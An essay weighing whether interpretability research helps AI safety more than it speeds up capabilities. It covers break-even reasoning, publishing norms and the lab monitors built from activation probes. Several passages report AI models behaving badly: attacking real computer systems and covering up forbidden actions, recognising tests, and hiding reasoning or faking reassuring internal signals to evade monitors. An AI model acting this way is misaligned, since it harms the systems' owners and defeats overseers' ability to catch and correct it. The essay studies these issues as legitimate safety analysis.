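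Potts also cites research on attention sinks. Attention heads distribute a fixed total of attention, and when no token is relevant to a head, most of its attention tends to go to the first few tokens, whatever they are. Discarding the oldest tokens to save memory can therefore break a model, and keeping a few of them largely fixes the problem. Potts says that sustained study of attention, including sinks, has led to many fundamental improvements. One commenter on Mamba similarly thought that fairly shallow interpretability helps capabilities more directly than the ambitious kind, especially by making models faster to run.

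Potts admits that much of this analysis was free-form and relied on intuition and trial and error, but still counts it as interpretability. Gao's verdict looks doubtful under such a broad definition, because almost any careful engineer who looks inside a model would be doing interpretability. But Gao was more plausibly talking about the research field whose growth plex wanted to explain. Attention sinks are weaker evidence for that field, since people trying to make models cheaper would have had good reason to investigate them even if nobody had worried about alignment.

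Attempts to apply interpretability have become more common. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 200 papers and sorted the applications into improving alignment (including safety and bias), capability (including reasoning and the use of several languages) and efficiency (including cheaper training). The survey describes one general procedure for all of these, which is to find the components responsible for a behaviour and then change them. This is good evidence that the methods are dual-use. We can't infer much from it about how much they achieve, because a paper may report an improvement on only one small model, and labs may never adopt it.

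Goodfire, an investor-backed interpretability company, is trying to make such improvements routine. Its "intentional design" approach uses what researchers can see inside a model to shape what the model learns in training, and the company has reported fewer hallucinations as a result. Whether this is a counterfactual gain depends on how much the same effort could have reduced hallucinations through ordinary training. Critics of training on interpretability signals object that a model could learn to produce reassuring signals while still behaving badly, which would make the signals useless for monitoring.

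### What safety has gained

For a long time the safety record was no better. In the 2023 discussion of H3, one commenter could name only activation addition as a new alignment method that had come from interpretability. It changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Others suggested a few more methods, such as editing the facts a model has stored. The first commenter thought there had been far more attempts to use interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, and that the capabilities attempts were better.

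Potts was still disappointed in 2025 and concluded that he had no safety success story for interpretability to point to. He thought gains in safety had mostly come from testing how models behave, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing its later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit to do this.

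By then some researchers were changing their methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and now tried to solve particular safety problems directly and measure its progress. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced him. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Interpretability seems well suited to this problem, because good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if it behaves well only when it recognises a test.

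The strongest evidence that interpretability has helped safety is from late 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to monitor their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer is activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Further layers use AI reviewers and investigators, and people respond to what the system finds. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text.

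Jack Lindsey's update also explains why Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months, after years of mainly trying to break models down into understandable parts. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Meanwhile, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and its own written explanation may be unreliable.

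These uses are quite different from the original hope of mechanistic interpretability, since a probe can flag suspicious activity without anyone knowing how the model produced it. These uses also don't look much like the future plex predicted, in which labs repurpose the tools to build better products. At least in this case, Anthropic has moved a team towards safety work that produces useful results sooner.

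It is harder to say how much danger the monitors have averted. Anthropic's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and for now a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning might catch many of the same incidents. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, more incidents will be detectable only by monitoring their internals.

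## Is research that helps both safety and capabilities worth doing?

Interpretability research now helps labs monitor their models, and it has helped somewhat in designing better ones. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much it speeds up safety work and capabilities work, and on how much more dangerous powerful AI would be if it arrived sooner.

### Differential development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop. Too many independent powers could develop it, and for the most dangerous technologies a single breach of a ban might be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, that would mean developing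 vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons.

He also considered developments that help attack and defence equally, and called them neutral for security unless a responsible country makes them and so extends its lead over potential enemies. Dual-use interpretability may do harm even if it helps safety and capabilities equally, because laws, treaties and security at the labs also take time, and interpretability does little to speed them up. If it brings powerful AI forward by a year, people have a year less to do that work.

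In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology. Later writers who apply the idea mostly treat AI as the danger. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues name advanced AI as one of the risks that people hope to manage by speeding up protective technology and holding back dangerous technology.

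### A break-even rule

The principle is easy to apply to a vaccine. For a project that speeds up both sides, one needs at least a rough sum. Let R be the risk of catastrophe that the project removes, m the number of months by which it brings dangerous AI forward, and c the risk that each lost month adds. The project makes the world safer if

R > m × c

Of these, c is probably the hardest to estimate. A LessWrong user commenting on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by something like 10%, and that this could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is. If dangerous AI is ten years away at the current speed, going 10% faster brings it about 11 months closer. That puts c between about 0.01 and 0.1 percentage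 points per month.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project removes 0.05 percentage points of risk but shortens the time available by one month. If c is 0.01, the project reduces risk by 0.04 points overall. If c is 0.1, it increases risk by 0.05 points. Two people could agree about everything interpretability does and still disagree about whether to do it, because one of them thinks a month matters more. Someone who still held Bostrom's 2002 view might even make c negative and count capability gains in the project's favour.

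### Why the safety might come too late

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan think interpretability's potential to advance capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because better tools give better insights for both. If so, the short list of capability gains so far isn't very reassuring, since it may only mean that the tools have been too crude to help much with either.

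But proportionality doesn't change whether the research is worth doing. If tools that are twice as good remove twice as much risk and take away twice as many months, both sides of the inequality double. The stakes are higher, but the inequality still holds if it held before.

Nate Soares raises a stronger objection, which is about timing. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (McKernon and Shovelain, 2023) quotes his prediction that a field successful enough to matter strategically will stumble across serious capability improvements "before it saves us". On this view, faster capabilities progress takes away months of preparation time along the way, while most of the safety benefit comes at the end. If dangerous AI arrives in between, the world will have lost that time without getting the protection.

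Lucius, one of the people whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thinks proper alignment would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that was roughly as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Lucius expects that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because people found today's designs mostly by guesswork and the hardware could probably support much better ones.

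Soares still supports interpretability. He considers it some of the best research that many people can do in small steps, and in 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to findings that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thought it much more important to stop people from publishing direct capabilities research. He asked interpretability researchers to admit that the tradeoff exists and to be ready to keep their findings private before the serious capabilities gains arrive.

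The monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic are some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this, because they work without anything like the level of understanding Lucius describes. Soares will find them less reassuring than most people will, since he expects methods that work on today's models to fail on much more capable ones.

In the LessWrong discussion of H3, a commenter argued that people can use any finding for either safety or capabilities, but that alignment is harder and has far fewer people working on it. Even a finding equally useful for both would therefore mostly be used to build better models.

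One user replied that this doesn't clearly follow. Capabilities research may be easier because there are many ways to make progress, so one more method may add nothing, while a single workable method could help enormously in a field where hardly anything works. Under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, another user drew the opposite conclusion from the same headcount, arguing that publishing should be very good for relative progress because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities.

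The reply seems right about ordinary findings. Engineers already have many alternatives to attention that need less computation, so one more hint from interpretability won't change much. However, Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of publications to have most of the impact. Their example is superposition, which lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons. A breakthrough in understanding it could make models far easier to interpret. It could also lead to designs that need a tenth of the computation, and engineers don't have many other ways to save that much.

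### The case for going ahead

Neel Nanda concedes much of this. He expects that really understanding models would help both capabilities and alignment, and that the two benefits would be fairly correlated, but he thinks interpretability is far better on balance than most capabilities work. He wants a large field that includes academics, some of whom will be excited about more capable models, so he considers "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He thinks barriers to sharing would be toxic to such a field. He also thinks that tracing every indirect effect of a project is too hard to be worth trying, and that newcomers especially worry about it far too much.

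Nanda cares more about what the field admires, and would be sad to see making models better become the high-status thing to do. The field may not develop as he hopes. Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* advises researchers to win over sceptics with more concrete improvements to models, and to "diversify away from AI safety". If they take that advice, Nanda's case for growing the field becomes weaker, because he was arguing for a particular kind of field.

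In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can change the order in which things get built. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Yet he estimated that interpretability would take five to ten years to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models. On these estimates, such AI might well arrive first, so he wanted more researchers to join the field. He also hoped that export controls on chips would give them an extra year or two.

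If progress really is unstoppable, m is close to zero and almost any gain in safety justifies the research. But progress that can't be stopped could still be sped up, and Amodei also promises that Anthropic will use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage. He adds that competitors who dislike this should invest more in interpretability too. He has in mind mostly industries that need explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law can require a lender to explain a decision. Interpretability would open these new markets to AI without necessarily making it more capable, though the revenue could help pay for bigger models.

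Some people think it would be good for safety if understandable systems were worth more commercially. One forum user argued that companies would then have a reason to keep their systems understandable, and that otherwise they would drop whatever transparency they have for a slight improvement in performance. The user's example was a model that reasons in its internal numbers instead of in text that people can read. This example is more pressing now that Claude Mythos 5.2 is good at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

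The weak point is that understandable designs may not stay understandable. Hobbhahn and Chan expect engineers to combine and modify them by trial and error until they are hard to interpret again. Another commenter pointed out that someone could build a powerful AI out of well-understood parts and still not understand the result. Stephen Casper, whom Hobbhahn and Chan also asked, observed that most techniques for making a model more interpretable make it worse at its task. Developers will need some other reason to adopt such techniques, but publishing them poses little danger.

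### Measuring safety and capability separately

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is less willing to accept arguments about what might happen. When someone on LessWrong claimed that useful interpretability tools are the kind known to speed up capabilities, he asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that they had decisively influenced. In his view, the track record showed pretty much no capabilities externalities. Someone offered Hyena as an example. Hendrycks granted that safety and capabilities are hard to separate in theory, but said researchers can separate them by measurement. They can apply a method, then check whether it helps with a safety goal, such as detecting hidden triggers planted in a model, and whether it also improves general ability. Without such checks, he thought, people get away with asking everyone to trust their intuitions.

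He and his colleagues later checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability (Ren, Basart et al., 2024, *Safetywashing*). They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the weighting that best captured how the models differed. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. Then they compared the models' ranking on it with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that both rankings put the models in the same order, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

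| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety benchmarks look much like additional capability benchmarks. A lab could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a lab would need some other way to reduce it.

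Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks, so their results don't show whether interpretability research favours safety or capabilities. Hendrycks's kind of before-and-after test would be more direct, but it would only measure how a method changes a model. It would miss what readers later do with the idea, which is much of what plex is worried about. For example, disabling induction heads in Anthropic's experiments only made models worse, so a before-and-after test would have found no capability gain, yet the paper still helped to inspire H3 and Hyena.

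### Publish, withhold or change the question

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case. A risky finding would first go to a few trusted people in a private document. Safer ones could go on LessWrong, then on a public preprint server, and finally to a big conference, where most readers care more about capabilities than alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights the riskiest, methods that only detect something less risky, and the discovery of another circuit hardly risky. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar topics, so a limited release might lose little of it. Limiting release would hurt junior researchers more, since they need publications to get noticed.

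But somebody has to recognise the risky findings beforehand. One commenter doubted that anyone could, and expected the risks to become clear only years after publication. Hobbhahn and Chan warn against drawing too much from past experience. Five minor publications that did no harm are weak evidence that a major one will be harmless, and no one can take a finding back once it is online.

With what he calls magic coordination powers, Soares would go further and create a large interpretability community that shared all its research internally, kept it from the rest of the world, and promised not to use it for capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough. Nobody seems to know how to build such a community. One commenter who favoured closed research mostly meant keeping results within one research group, but also wondered about a private version of LessWrong whose readers would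 make written promises.

Closed research can also advance capabilities, because some of the main interpretability teams work inside frontier labs. Secrecy keeps their findings from competitors, but not from the colleagues training the next model. Soares's promise therefore matters more than secrecy, and Anthropic hasn't made it.

Casper and Nanda both suggest that if a project would be harmful to publish, it is usually better to do a different one. McKernon and Shovelain think it is much safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because developers could use what they learn about its planning to train it to plan better. They also think it is much safer to make models understandable to humans than to other AIs, since an AI that understood its own workings could improve itself more easily. In 2023 they cited GPT-4 explaining single neurons in the much older GPT-2. Automated interpretability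 has since become one of the field's main research directions, so researchers haven't followed that advice.

One participant in the H3 discussion argued that broad, ambitious research is more likely than research on narrow questions to help with problems that nobody knew to look for. That seems a fair reason to keep doing some broad research, but by the same argument it is also more likely to produce unexpected capability gains.

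In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call mechanistic interpretability inherently dual-use but don't think this justifies restricting the research. They argue that openness lets outsiders check results and discover failures that might otherwise stay hidden, though they make an exception for some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour.

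In the survey, though, "dual-use" means misuse. An attacker could learn from a published circuit how a model recognises dangerous requests, then write one the model won't recognise. Researchers can limit this harm by warning the developer and waiting for a fix before they publish. No such fix exists for an idea that makes every lab's next model cheaper to train. So even if the survey's conclusion is right about attackers, it doesn't answer plex's worry about timelines.

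### Who will cite it?

In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, plex proposes that researchers quickly test a project by asking "Who will cite my work?" rather than whether they can think of a story in which the work does good.

The evidence on the induction heads paper is mixed. The H3, Hyena and Mamba papers all cite it, and Hobbhahn and Chan confirmed with the researchers behind two capabilities papers that it had been a core motivation. But safety researchers cite it too, and Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in three parts of their survey. Citation counts can't show whether the architectures would have been developed without the paper, and they miss any ideas that labs use in secret.

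The test is probably most useful before a project starts, when it makes people picture their likely readers. Someone about to explain how Transformers recall earlier text could have guessed that people trying to replace Transformers would be interested, while someone building a detector for one kind of deception would expect a different audience.

### Compared with what?

A project can pass the break-even rule and still be a poor use of a researcher's time. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. It suggests that if Google DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would probably have played a bigger part than interpretability.

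Barez and colleagues also take the cost seriously. Training one kind of interpretability tool for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours, and frontier models are far larger. They warn that heavy spending on such methods could delay simpler safeguards, and want investors to estimate first how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere. They also report that AI agents investigating other models got no clear benefit from current mechanistic interpretability tools.

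Their best example on the other side involves models that researchers trained to hide bad behaviour. Standard behavioural tests missed it, but other researchers could detect it from the models' internal activity. Interpretability is most worth people's time when a model might be hiding something. For problems that show up in ordinary use, like GPT-4o's sycophancy, methods that take less work will often be enough.
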